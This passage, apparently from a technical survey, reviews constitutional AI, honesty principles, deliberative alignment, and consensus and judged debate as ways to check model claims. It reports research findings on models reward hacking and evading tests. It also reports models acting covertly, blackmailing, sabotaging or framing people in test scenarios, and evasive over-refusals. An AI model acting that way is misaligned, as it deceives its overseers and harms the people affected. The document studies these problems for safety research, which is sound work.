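In the second phase, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt. A separate feedback model receives both answers and a principle drawn from a second set of 16, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful answer. A program then reads the probabilities that the feedback model assigns to the replies "A" and "B".

For the antibiotics question, answer A might recommend taking the leftover pills and answer B might advise against it. If the feedback model gives "A" a probability of 0.06 and "B" a probability of 0.54, the program rescales them to add up to 1, which makes the label for this pair 0.9 in favour of B.

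These labels train a preference model, which gives any single answer a score. In the standard form, the scores *s*_A and *s*_B imply a probability that B is the better answer:

P(B is better) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*_B − *s*_A)).

Training adjusts the preference model to reduce the loss

loss = −*q* × ln P(B is better) − (1 − *q*) × ln(1 − P(B is better)),

where *q* is the feedback model's label for B. The loss is lowest when the two probabilities match, which happens when *s*_B − *s*_A = ln(*q* / (1 − *q*)). A label of 0.9 therefore pushes B's score towards a lead of about 2.2, and a label of 0.5 pushes the scores together.

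Reinforcement learning then uses the scores as rewards, so the finished model should be more likely to give someone with a cold the answer that antibiotics won't help. The preference model scores each answer using only what it learned from the feedback model's judgments, including the mistaken ones, without the principles as input.

Bai and colleagues found that probabilities worked much better as labels than verdicts of 0 or 1. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, because the written reasoning usually ended by naming the better answer. Limiting the labels to between 40% and 60% gave better results. At 60%, the target lead is only about 0.4, so a single overconfident verdict has less influence.

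Humans contributed 32 principles, some worked examples and some of the prompts to the harmlessness training. These made up a small part of the data.

| Data | Amount |
|---|---|
| Prompts designed to provoke harm | 42,496 written by people, 140,335 by a model |
| Revised answers to those prompts | 4 per prompt, about 731,000 in all |
| Helpfulness prompts, written by people | 135,296, with 2 sampled answers each |
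| Harmlessness comparisons, labelled by a model | 182,831 |
| Helpfulness comparisons, labelled by people | 135,296 |
| Extra prompts for reinforcement learning, written by a model | 491,142 on harm, 474,300 on helpfulness |

### Less harm and fewer evasions

Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers talk to pairs of models and choose the better reply, in 8,135 comparisons for harmlessness and 10,274 for helpfulness. Models trained in both phases were significantly less harmful than models trained on human feedback about harm, and were also less harmful at a given level of helpfulness. Most of this improvement came from the second phase. After the first phase alone, the model was still more harmful than the one trained on human feedback.

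The comparison between human and AI labels isn't quite fair. The crowdworkers whose judgements trained the human-feedback model had rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". For the new tests, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer a reply that explained the objection over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The human-feedback model therefore lost points for evasiveness that its training had encouraged. Some of the constitutional model's lead probably comes from a better definition of a good answer, which better instructions to human labellers might also have provided.

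When trained for too long, the model became harsh or told users "you are valid, valued, and cared for" whatever they had asked, which is a mild case of reward hacking. In the first phase, a preference model trained on human judgements scored each successive revision as more harmless but less helpful. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also says that the method makes models less helpful, and that the model-written training data can make small models collapse, as happened with Llama 3 8B.

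#### Skipping the critique

Bai and colleagues tested whether the critique was necessary by having models revise their answers without one. Revisions with a critique scored higher on harmlessness for small models, but the difference was barely noticeable for large ones. The researchers kept the critiques because a written criticism might make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

I would be misleading to read such a critique as an account of why the answer changed.

 

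If a large model revises just as well without the critique, the critique may contribute little to the improvement, and a better answer can still follow an inaccurate critique. Someone checking a claim needs the criticism itself to be right, which this training does not require.

The number of principles did not significantly affect the harmlessness scores either. Bai and colleagues expected more principles to produce more varied revisions, which would help the later reinforcement learning.

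### What a principle can do for a factual claim

None of the 16 critique principles concerns truth. Two of the 16 comparison principles mention honesty, both times alongside helpfulness and harmlessness. But a developer could add a principle such as "do not assert what you cannot support", because the method isn't limited to harm.

This principle would work on the antibiotics claim, which the model has enough information to correct. For Adam Kalai's birthday, the model can at best detect that it has no basis for its date and change the answer to "I don't know".

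The second phase has the same limit. If the two answers are 3 July and 15 June, the feedback model has no good basis for preferring either, even if one is correct. If one answer is "I don't know", the principle favours it, provided the feedback model can detect that the other answer is a guess. A feedback model that preferred "I don't know" to every date would train the generator to say "I don't know" even when it could give the correct date.

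Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gets 57 right of the 60 it is highly confident on, 10 of the 20 it is moderately confident on, and 2 of the 20 it is unsure on. The table shows what happens if training teaches it to decline some of the questions.

| The model declines when it is | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 69 | 31 | 0 |
| Unsure | 67 | 13 | 20 |
| Unsure or moderately confident | 57 | 3 | 40 |

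Declining removes most of the wrong answers but adds no right ones, and the three confident errors remain. The principle also doesn't specify how confident the model must be to answer. Like a critic's threshold for reporting a finding, this depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the model should answer only when its confidence is above 90%. "Do not assert what you cannot support" doesn't give that ratio, so each model that applies the principle has to assume one.

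#### Measured effects

Training can improve calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a model with only 4 billion weights can be as well calibrated as leading models. Among several leading models, higher accuracy didn't go with fewer hallucinations or better calibration. This supports the distinction in the table between knowing more and declining more. But this training targeted calibration directly, so the result doesn't show that training on a general honesty principle would have the same effect.

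There is less evidence on how constitutions affect accuracy. In *Reflect*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models revise their answers under principles at the time of use, and found no significant effect on GSM8K or on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) trained models on two different constitutions and found little difference in their benchmark scores. Both results would be expected if principles change how a model answers more than what it knows. Neither study directly tested a principle about unsupported claims.

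#### Honesty in the published documents

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, covers honesty in much more detail than the 2022 principles. It tells Claude to sincerely assert only what it believes to be true, to avoid even white lies, and to express neither more nor less confidence than it has. It also rules out misleading people with technically true statements. Persuasive essays and role-play that a user requests don't count as sincere assertions.

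These provisions concern whether what the model writes matches what it believes, so far as it has beliefs. A model that confidently gives a false date has not broken them if its training made that date seem right.

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised it around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. The first version, from May 2024, was more specific about uncertainty. It ranked a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Most benchmarks give the last three the same score, which creates the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues criticised.

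### Writing the principles

A constitution can be very short. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, tested whether a model could learn general ethical behaviour from a single principle. The largest models could, becoming harmless and expressing no interest in motives such as power, which the principle didn't mention. But more detailed constitutions gave better control over particular kinds of harm. For factual claims, a general principle of honesty might likewise need more specific rules, such as one to give the year of every statistic.

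A good overall score doesn't show that any one principle had an effect. *C3AI* (February 2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a trained model follows each principle in its constitution. A developer who adds a principle about unsupported claims therefore needs a separate test of whether the model makes fewer of them.

Developers can also derive principles from people's preferences, but a preference alone doesn't show the reason for it. In an example from *Beyond Preferences*, a user wrote "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and two models asked what this meant. The annotator preferred the longer reply because the shorter one seemed snarky and dismissive, but someone who saw only the choice might infer a principle in favour of detail. Bell and colleagues built their constitution from annotators' written reasons and people's general statements about how AI should behave. The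 general statements matter because people seldom encounter serious safety problems in ordinary chats and so rarely mention them when reacting to those chats. Survey participants preferred this constitution to one inferred from choices alone.

#### Rules, reasons and cases

A model has to interpret even a carefully worded principle. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares this with the work of a judge. Courts make a rule more definite by applying it to many cases, and when rules and precedents don't settle a case, judges weigh the competing interests. Caputo argues that developers should likewise combine principles with cases.

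A model could interpret the principle "Support your claims" in many ways. A few examples would narrow the meaning by showing, for instance, that a remembered quotation needs a source but the boiling point of water doesn't. If the model also learns a reason for the principle, such as that readers may act on a figure without checking it, it has some basis for deciding cases the examples don't cover.

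#### When principles conflict

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked systematically for conflicts. They generated over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values and had twelve leading models respond. The models' responses diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of the requests.

A constitution that includes both honesty and following instructions needs to specify which comes first when they conflict. For example, a user may ask for a paragraph for a board presentation stating, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely cut IT costs by 50%. If the model complies, the board may believe an unsupported claim, but if it adds a caveat, it disobeys the user.

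Zhang and colleagues then checked five OpenAI models against the 2025 Model Spec. All five broke the spec on 0.7% of requests where they gave similar responses, and on 9.7% of requests where they disagreed most. When very different responses all break the rules, the rules may leave no acceptable response, although some of those requests may be harder.

#### How far models agree

Three models judged whether each response complied with the spec: Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results cover 5,000 responses.

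| Judges | Agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 | 67.5% | 51% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 51% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 54% |

The last column follows from the share of responses each judge flagged: 48.1% for Claude, 35.5% for o3 and 36.5% for Gemini. The judges' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. On requests like these, replacing one judge with another would change roughly a quarter to a third of the verdicts.

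Many disagreements were about interpretation. One parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model provided it. o3 accepted the response because nothing in it was false, but Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because leaving out two well-established theories made it inaccurate. Anyone checking claims also has to decide whether an omission counts as an error.

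The measured failure rate also depends on how the judges' verdicts are combined. Of the requests where the OpenAI models disagreed most, all five failed on 9.7% when the judges decided by majority vote, and on 49.4% when an objection from any one judge was enough.

*CAPE* (Ball, 2025) reports a similar figure, 67% agreement between models on constitutional AI critiques. Ball was proposing a rival method, so Zhang and colleagues' results are the better guide. However, Zhang and colleagues deliberately used difficult requests, so models probably agree more often on ordinary ones.

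### Rubrics and programs

One way to get more consistent judgements is to replace a broad principle with a rubric, a list of specific requirements that a judge checks one at a time. A common reward is the weighted share of requirements that an answer meets:

reward = (sum of the weights of the requirements met) / (sum of all the weights).

Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for the right dose, 3 for a warning about interactions and 2 for stating what is uncertain. An answer with only the right dose and the warning earns a reward of 0.8. One that gets the dose wrong but meets the other two requirements earns 0.5, which is too high if the wrong dose is dangerous. Developers can instead give answers with a dangerous dose no reward.

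A rubric written for a particular question can give the judge information it may lack, such as the right dose, which a general principle can't do. But an expert has to write and check a rubric for each question. The proof scoring by Shao and colleagues requires less of this work because it uses one set of standards for every problem, but the critic then has to find the errors itself.

Ball measured how much specific wording helps. Five people judged 500 model outputs in three ways.

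| Question | Agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Is this good medical advice? | 63.2% | 0.42 |
| Does it recommend only approved drugs and flag reasons not to take them? | 84.7% | 0.73 |
| Does a program that encodes the policy report a violation? | 98.9% | 0.98 |

The last result is unsurprising, because people who run the same program should get the same answer. The rise from 0.42 to 0.73 is more useful to know about, since it came from changing only the wording. Ball also reports that training with such specifications reduced violations by 81% compared with a standard method that trains on preferences.

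Rewording a principle can make it easier to agree on whether an answer meets it, but the new wording may test for something easier. Ball suggests replacing "well-supported claim" with a requirement that every factual statement cite one of the documents provided. A program can check that a citation is there, but an answer can meet the requirement by citing a document that doesn't support the claim, so someone still has to read the document.

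### Having the model reason about the rules

In Bai and colleagues' method, the finished model never has to consult the principles. Deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2024, trains a model to recall the relevant rules and reason about them before it answers. A model first gets the rules in its prompt and writes reasoning and answers, and a judge model that also has the rules selects good examples. The developers then remove the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the model on these examples, so it has to learn the rules. Finally, they train it with reinforcement learning, using rewards from a judge that can read the rules.

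Guan and colleagues reported that this made models harder to trick into harmful answers and less likely to refuse harmless requests. In 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI used the method to train models not to act covertly, for example by withholding or distorting relevant information. In their tests, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. The trained models were also more likely to recognise that they were being tested, which may explain part of the fall.

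### Supplying principles at the time of use

A hospital and a school may need different principles, and few organisations can retrain a model. *Reflect* applies a constitution without training the model. The model receives the whole constitution with the user's question and writes a first answer. It then rates that answer from 1 to 5 on each principle. If any rating is below 3, the model criticises and revises the answer. Otherwise, it keeps the first answer.

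The method uses the ratings to revise only the answers that fail, which is meant to protect answers that are already good. A question takes two model calls if the first answer passes and three if it doesn't. Bell and colleagues found that the method improved conformity to the principles and was particularly good at reducing rare but serious violations. They suggest that models are better at recognising a violation in a finished answer than at avoiding it while writing. This is plausible for rules about tone or stereotypes, because the evidence is in the text.

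In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained five models to draft, criticise and revise an answer within a single response. The models first imitated examples of this process, most of which GPT-4.1 had written. Each example came with 8 to 15 principles drawn from a pool of 125, so that the models would learn to apply principles in general instead of memorising a fixed set.

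Reinforcement learning then rewarded a model when a judge preferred its revision to its draft. This reward alone would encourage bad drafts, because they are easy to improve. So the judge also compared each draft with the original model's answer, and the trained model lost reward if its draft was worse.

Bell and colleagues tested the trained models on principles that weren't in the training set. A judge model preferred the trained models' answers in 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons with models that only had the principles in their prompt, and in 66.8% to 86.9% of comparisons with prompted critique and revision. The advantage also held for medical and financial principles. They left out law because they had trouble validating the judge in that field.

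These win rates measure how well the judge thinks an answer fits the principles, so they don't show that its factual claims are true. The imitation examples may also encourage unnecessary changes, since Bell and colleagues wanted the models to attempt revisions and selected the examples so that two thirds contained one.

### Whether the training carries over

A developer can't train a model on every situation it will meet. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied how far training on principles carries over to new situations. The tests used fictional scenarios in which a model can blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of them.

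They first trained it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the model behaved well, and the rate fell only to 15%. They then generated new examples with an added instruction to think carefully about ethics, and removed that instruction before training. The model in these examples behaved just as well but explained its reasons more fully. Training on them reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set reduced it to about 1%.

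Another set of examples consisted of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. About 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well on the test as about 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling it. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader assessment of misbehaviour, which is better evidence that the training had generalised.

In the last step of producing the advice, much as in Bai and colleagues' first phase, Claude reviewed each conversation against the relevant part of its constitution and rewrote the reply. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. This result is consistent with the earlier finding that large models can do without a critique, because Bai and colleagues skipped only the critique and kept the revision.

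Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Together these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. But the models gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", so they hadn't fully taken on the character the documents described.

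*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026), from Anthropic's interpretability team, is less encouraging. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues chose their best methods after seeing others fail. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like the blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations more often than later models.

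They trace the original problem to a gap in the training data. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all its harmlessness training consisted of chats without tools, while the tests had the model use tools and act on its own. Honesty training could have a similar gap. A model that admits uncertainty in a chat may still state guesses as facts in a report based on searches, so developers need to test it in both settings.

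## Having several models discuss until they agree

Consensus debate addresses a particular question someone has asked, unlike constitutional training. There is no separate judge, so models with the right answer have to persuade the others or at least outnumber them.

### The procedure

Du, Li and colleagues (2023) set out the usual form in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*:

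1. Several copies of a model answer the question separately and give their reasons.
2. A program shows each copy the others' answers and reasons and asks for an updated answer.
3. The program repeats step 2 for a set number of rounds.
4. The most common answer in the last round becomes the final answer.

In one example, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy of ChatGPT guessed 40 rubies and answered 225 gems. The other calculated 140 rubies and 280 emeralds and gave the right total, 595. After reading the second copy's answer, the first corrected the rubies but miscounted the emeralds. In the next round it also answered 595.

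The table gives the percentage of right answers by GPT-3.5 on about 100 questions per test. The debates had three copies and two rounds.

| | One answer | Self-revision | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0 | 72.1 | 69.0 | 81.8 |
| GSM8K | 77.0 | 75.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| MMLU | 63.9 | 57.7 | – | 71.1 |

The vote seems to have used only three answers, fewer than the debate generated. It scored four points lower than the debate on GSM8K, which is within the margin of error. Du and colleagues also found that some debates ended with the models confidently agreeing on a wrong answer.

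### Choices in setting up a debate

More copies and more rounds of discussion both helped GPT-3.5 with arithmetic, though the gains stopped after about four rounds. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) later found that gains stopped sooner in ten mixed teams of small open models. Accuracy rose from 84.6% before any exchange to 87.2% after one, and three more rounds added nothing.

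The debaters can be copies of one model or different models. On 20 GSM8K problems, ChatGPT solved 14, Google's Bard solved 11, and the two together solved 17. A simpler way to get variety is to give each copy a role, such as doctor or mathematician, which raised GPT-3.5's MMLU score from 71.1% to 74.2%. But when Ferreira and colleagues tried personas with 23 small models, teams with three nearly identical personas scored 4 to 7 points lower on three tests than teams with no personas. More varied personas lowered scores slightly less. Many of the personas were deliberately odd, such as a Zen master who speaks in koans, so sensible roles may do less harm.

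The program can show each model the others' reasoning or only their answers. The reasoning gives the model something to check but takes more tokens to read. The program can also hide which model wrote what, which removes one reason to defer to a particular model, although each model can still count how many others gave each answer. Du and colleagues got longer debates and better answers when they told the copies to treat the others' opinions as "additional advice", which made the copies slower to change their answers.

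### Majority vote as the baseline

Suppose a question has two possible answers and five models answer independently, each with a 60% chance of being right. The chance that at least three are right is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.68.

So the vote is right 68% of the time without any discussion. If the models all copy one model's answer, the vote is right 60% of the time, the same as that model alone. When the models tend to be wrong, voting makes a wrong answer even more likely.

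| Independent answers | Vote is right if each answer is right 60% of the time | Vote is right if each answer is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 9 | 73% | 27% |
| 15 | 79% | 21% |

When a question has more than two possible answers, a vote can pick the right one even if most votes are wrong, as long as the wrong votes are split among different answers. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) prove in *Debate or Vote* that the vote's chance of being right approaches 100% as more independent answers are added, if the right answer is the most likely one. Real models share errors, so extra votes improve accuracy less than they do in the table.

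A debate among three models over three rounds generates nine answers, so the fair comparison is with a vote over nine answers. On seven tests, Choi and colleagues compared debates among five copies of a model with a vote over the five initial answers, so the vote used fewer answers than the debates.

| | One answer | Best form of debate | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1 | 73.8 | 76.9 |
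| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0 | 69.9 | 72.4 |

For Qwen, the whole gap between debate and voting comes from one test, simple arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and debate 76%. Both averaged about 73% on the other six tests. That is still a poor result for debate, because it used more computation.

Whether debate or voting scores higher can also depend on the scoring method. A program has to find the final answer in each reply, and it may miss a right answer in an unexpected format. With Du and colleagues' extraction method, debate beat voting on GSM8K by 75.3% to 67.0%. When Choi and colleagues had the models put their answers in a fixed format, voting beat debate by 94.0% to 88.7%.

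### Why exchange alone may not help

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. In their account, each model has a weight for every possible answer, and the probability that it gives a particular answer is that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, the model adds 1 to an answer's weight for every model that gave that answer, including itself.

Suppose five identical models start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so each has a 60% belief in the right answer. On average, three of the five answer correctly, which takes the weights to 6 and 4, still 60%. If all five happen to be right, the weights become 8 and 2, and if none is, they become 3 and 7, but these swings cancel out on average. For a belief *p*, a total weight *S* and *n* answers seen,

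expected new belief = (*S* × *p* + *n* × *p*) / (*S* + *n*) = *p*.

Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. The exchange can also slightly reduce accuracy. In the example, a vote is right 68% of the time before the exchange and about 67% after it, because all five models have moved in the same direction and their answers are no longer independent.

The proof requires each model's belief to equal the average belief of the models it reads. This holds when the models are identical and all read each other, but it can fail when each model reads only its neighbours in a line or ring. If the models differ, the result may hold only for the group's average belief.

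The more doubtful assumption is that models count answers and ignore reasons. In the treasure-chest example, the first copy recalculated the rubies after seeing the other's working. Anything that gives right answers more influence than wrong ones breaks the neutrality. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proposes attaching confidence scores to the answers, which helps if the scores tend to be higher for right ones. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) proposes training models so that their private assessment of the discussion leans towards the truth.

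*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts Choi's theorem with one by Hu and colleagues (2025), which gives conditions under which debate beats voting. The theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about what models learn from each other's answers. Experiments are needed to determine which assumptions describe real models.

Choi's measurements fit the theory only roughly. Over five rounds, the share of individual Qwen answers that were right stayed at 80% on medical questions but fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic. When the program used the answer key to stop models abandoning right answers, the formal logic score after five rounds of debate rose from 50% to 68%. Since nobody has the key in practice, two substitutes instead steer models towards the majority answer. They raised the seven-test average to about 76%, roughly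 the same as a plain vote.

### The 2026 comparisons

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had teams of ten copies of a model discuss hard mathematics and science questions for three rounds. In one control, the copies revised their answers without seeing each other's. In the other, they read reasoning about unrelated problems. All three conditions ended with a vote. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

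| | Debate | Revising alone | Reading unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 58.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| Ministral-3-8B, mathematics | 20.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 39.3 | 41.0 | 40.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science | 60.7 | 66.7 | 65.0 |
| Ministral-3-8B, science | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science | 45.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 |

Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as revising alone and never scored higher, though the differences for Llama could be due to chance. In five of the six rows, it also scored lower than reading about a different problem. The program cut each peer's reasoning to about 140 tokens, which put debate at a disadvantage because the models may often have seen a conclusion without the full argument.

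Bertalanič and Fortuna describe three routes to failure:

- Models conform. Qwen gave the previous round's most common answer up to 85.5% of the time. Showing each copy two peers instead of nine reduced this only slightly on the mathematics questions.
- Models abandon right answers. Ministral did so 70% of the time on mathematics and corrected only 10.7% of its wrong answers. By the break-even formula for self-revision, such exchanges pay only when initial accuracy is below about 13%.
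- The vote discards a right answer that some model gave. On mathematics, at least one Ministral copy had the right answer for 53.0% of the problems, but the team got only 20.7% right.

The last measure overstates the loss on multiple-choice questions. Ten random guesses among four options would include the right one 94% of the time, but a vote among those guesses couldn't be expected to pick it out.

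Models sometimes change their answers for reasons unrelated to the other models. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, gave five copies of GPT-4o 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On the questions where the copies disagreed, 37% of answers changed when the researchers only asked for a second look. An experiment without this control would have attributed many of these changes to the influence of the other copies.

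| | Majority vote right | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on first answers | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Self-revision, then vote | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Seeing peers' answers, then vote | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| Seeing peers' answers and reasons, then vote | 77.35% | 7,019 |

Full debate used 57% more tokens than self-revision and was equally accurate. The majority answer was right under debate but wrong under self-revision on 107 questions, and the reverse was true on another 107. The share of individual answers to the disputed questions that were right rose from 42.2% to 45.9%, but this did not change the overall result.

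In a separate test, Hao and colleagues controlled how many of a model's four peers had the right answer. The model was right 5.6% of the time when none did, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. It was usually wrong when only one peer was right, as one would expect if models mostly adopt whichever answer more of their peers give.

Ferreira and colleagues compared debate with voting, using the same number of answers for each. Three models debating for three rounds averaged 84.4%, and a vote over nine separate answers averaged 84.8%. Debate took 1.6 times as long and used 3.4 times as many tokens, mostly because the models had to reread each other's messages. Debates between different models scored 1.04 points below votes among those same models, so the benefit of a mixed team came from using different models rather than from having them debate.

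They also found a technical fault that could have distorted the comparison. Long transcripts had filled some models' context windows (the amount of text a model can handle at once), leaving no room for an answer, and the scoring program counted the empty replies as wrong. Fixing the fault reduced debate's deficit in one comparison from 1.84 points to 0.06.

Reading can crowd out reasoning even when the window doesn't overflow. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, calculate the room left for reasoning as

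room = window − question − fixed overhead − (*n* − 1) × length of a message,

where *n* is the number of models. With a window of 2,000 tokens, a 200-token question, 300-token messages and negligible overhead, each of five debaters has 600 tokens left to reason in, while a model that only votes has 1,800. Voting matched or beat debate in 93% of their 980 settings, and debate was significantly ahead in 0.5%. Many of those settings had tight windows, however, and the gap nearly disappeared in loose ones.

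### Where debate did better

Some comparisons favour debate over voting. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports a slight average advantage for debate, with many wins and losses cancelling out. In *MADIAVE*, Huang and Caragea (2025) found a larger advantage when GPT-4o had to infer product details, such as a shoe's heel height, from a photo and a title. With ten model calls each, debate scored 87.91% and majority vote 86.69%, compared with 85.68% for a single answer.

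The 87.91% seems to combine results from different rounds, because each of the five product-category scores behind it equals the best that any round reached in that category. In another table, the same two-model debate scores 86.83% after all five rounds, which means it got only about two more of the 1,610 products right than the vote did. It scores 87.42% after two rounds, which took four calls. A short debate therefore looks useful here, possibly because one model can point out a detail in the photo that the other missed but can then check. By the third round, the models were making more answers worse than better.

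Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, split debate's effect into parts:

gain over voting = right minority answers recovered + right answers nobody had at first − right majority answers spoiled.

Suppose several models vote on 100 questions and get 70 right. On 12 of the others, at least one model had the right answer but was outvoted, and on the remaining 18 no model had it. If debate corrects 5 of the 12 and 1 of the 18 but gets 4 of the original 70 wrong, it gains two questions overall. To improve on the vote, debate needs questions where a minority of the models is right, and the models need some way to recognise the right answer.

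In one study, debates among copies of Qwen3-4B averaged 74.8% over eight tests, compared with 71.6% for a vote over 20 answers. Most of the difference comes from 60 questions on morality, where debate scored 50% and voting 30%. Without those questions, the averages are 78.3% for debate and 77.5% for voting. The older and smaller Qwen2.5-3B gained little from debate.

#### Preserving disagreement

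If models tend to adopt the majority's answer, one remedy is to stop repeating that answer to them. In *Hear Both Sides* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), another model reads each round's messages and passes on only those that disagree most with each other and with the majority. It selects whole messages and can't rewrite them. Each debater also sees the previous vote and a measure of how uncertain the model that wrote each message was.

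| | Standard debate | Majority vote | Selected messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 52.9 | 49.9 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.3 | 61.4 | 64.0 |
| Falcon3-7B | 72.2 | 73.3 | 74.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.9 | 68.5 | 71.1 |

The method beat voting with all four models when averaged over six tests, which is encouraging. But if the vote pooled only the first answers, as in Choi's experiments, it used much less computation than the method did. The method also gives minority answers more exposure, which is a risk when the majority is right.

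### When to try it, and signs of failure

Debate is most worth trying when the models disagree at first and a good reason is easy to recognise once stated, as with a slip in a calculation or an overlooked detail in a document. It may also suit text for which a program can't take a majority vote. When the copies in Du's experiments wrote biographies, they tended to drop the facts they disagreed on, and accuracy rose from 66.0% to 73.8%. A sensible start is two or three models and one exchange, compared with a vote over the same number of separate answers.

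Fast agreement is a warning sign, especially if the models agree much more than they do after revising alone. Qwen's agreement on the science questions was 90% after debate and 82% after separate revision, yet the debating team was less accurate. On a set of questions with known answers, users can also count how often models abandon right answers and how often a right answer given by at least one model loses the vote. If the models abandon more right answers than they recover, or the final vote is no more accurate than the first, the discussion isn't worth running.

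When nobody yet knows whether a claim is true, it is important to keep the models' first answers. If three copies of DeepSeek-V3 had discussed their three dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, they might well have settled on one, and a reader shown only that date would not know that they had first disagreed.

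## The rules of a debate before a judge, and why honesty might win

In judged debate, unlike consensus debate, someone outside the argument makes the decision, and that person may know much less than the debaters. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise models more capable than themselves. A person who can't do a backflip can still tell whether a robot has done one, so human feedback can train the robot. But that person may miss a subtle flaw in a long proof, and their feedback on the proof is then little use. In a debate, a second model points out the flaw, the first model replies, and they continue until the remaining dispute is simple enough for the person to judge.

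### The protocol

The basic game goes as follows:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, following an instruction such as to choose the debater who said the most useful true thing.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, and reinforcement learning trains both to win.

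Irving and colleagues intended the debates mainly for training. A trained model can give its answer in step 2 and stop there, so its users may never see a debate. Someone who wants to check a particular claim, however, has to run the whole game.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which the judge prefers. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when neither side can change the judge's mind again. It follows a single line of argument and leaves out the beaches, the weather and every other destination. If Alice switched to Hawaii halfway through, Bob should win, because Alice would have conceded that Alaska wasn't the best answer.

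The method depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as something to test in each setting.

#### Consultancy

The consultancy baseline, in which the judge questions a single model that has no opponent, comes from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) by Julian Michael and colleagues. Experimenters usually have the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusts the consultant gets half the answers right. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, many of the judges' errors in Michael's experiments with human consultants arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent could have pointed out that evidence.

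Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) added another baseline, in which the judge answers with no help. Without this baseline, an experimenter can't tell whether the debate helped or the judge already knew the answer.

### Choices in the rules

Irving and colleagues let debaters choose which answer to defend, so that nobody has to argue for a falsehood. Experimenters usually assign the right answer to one debater and a wrong answer to the other, to test whether the honest debater wins.

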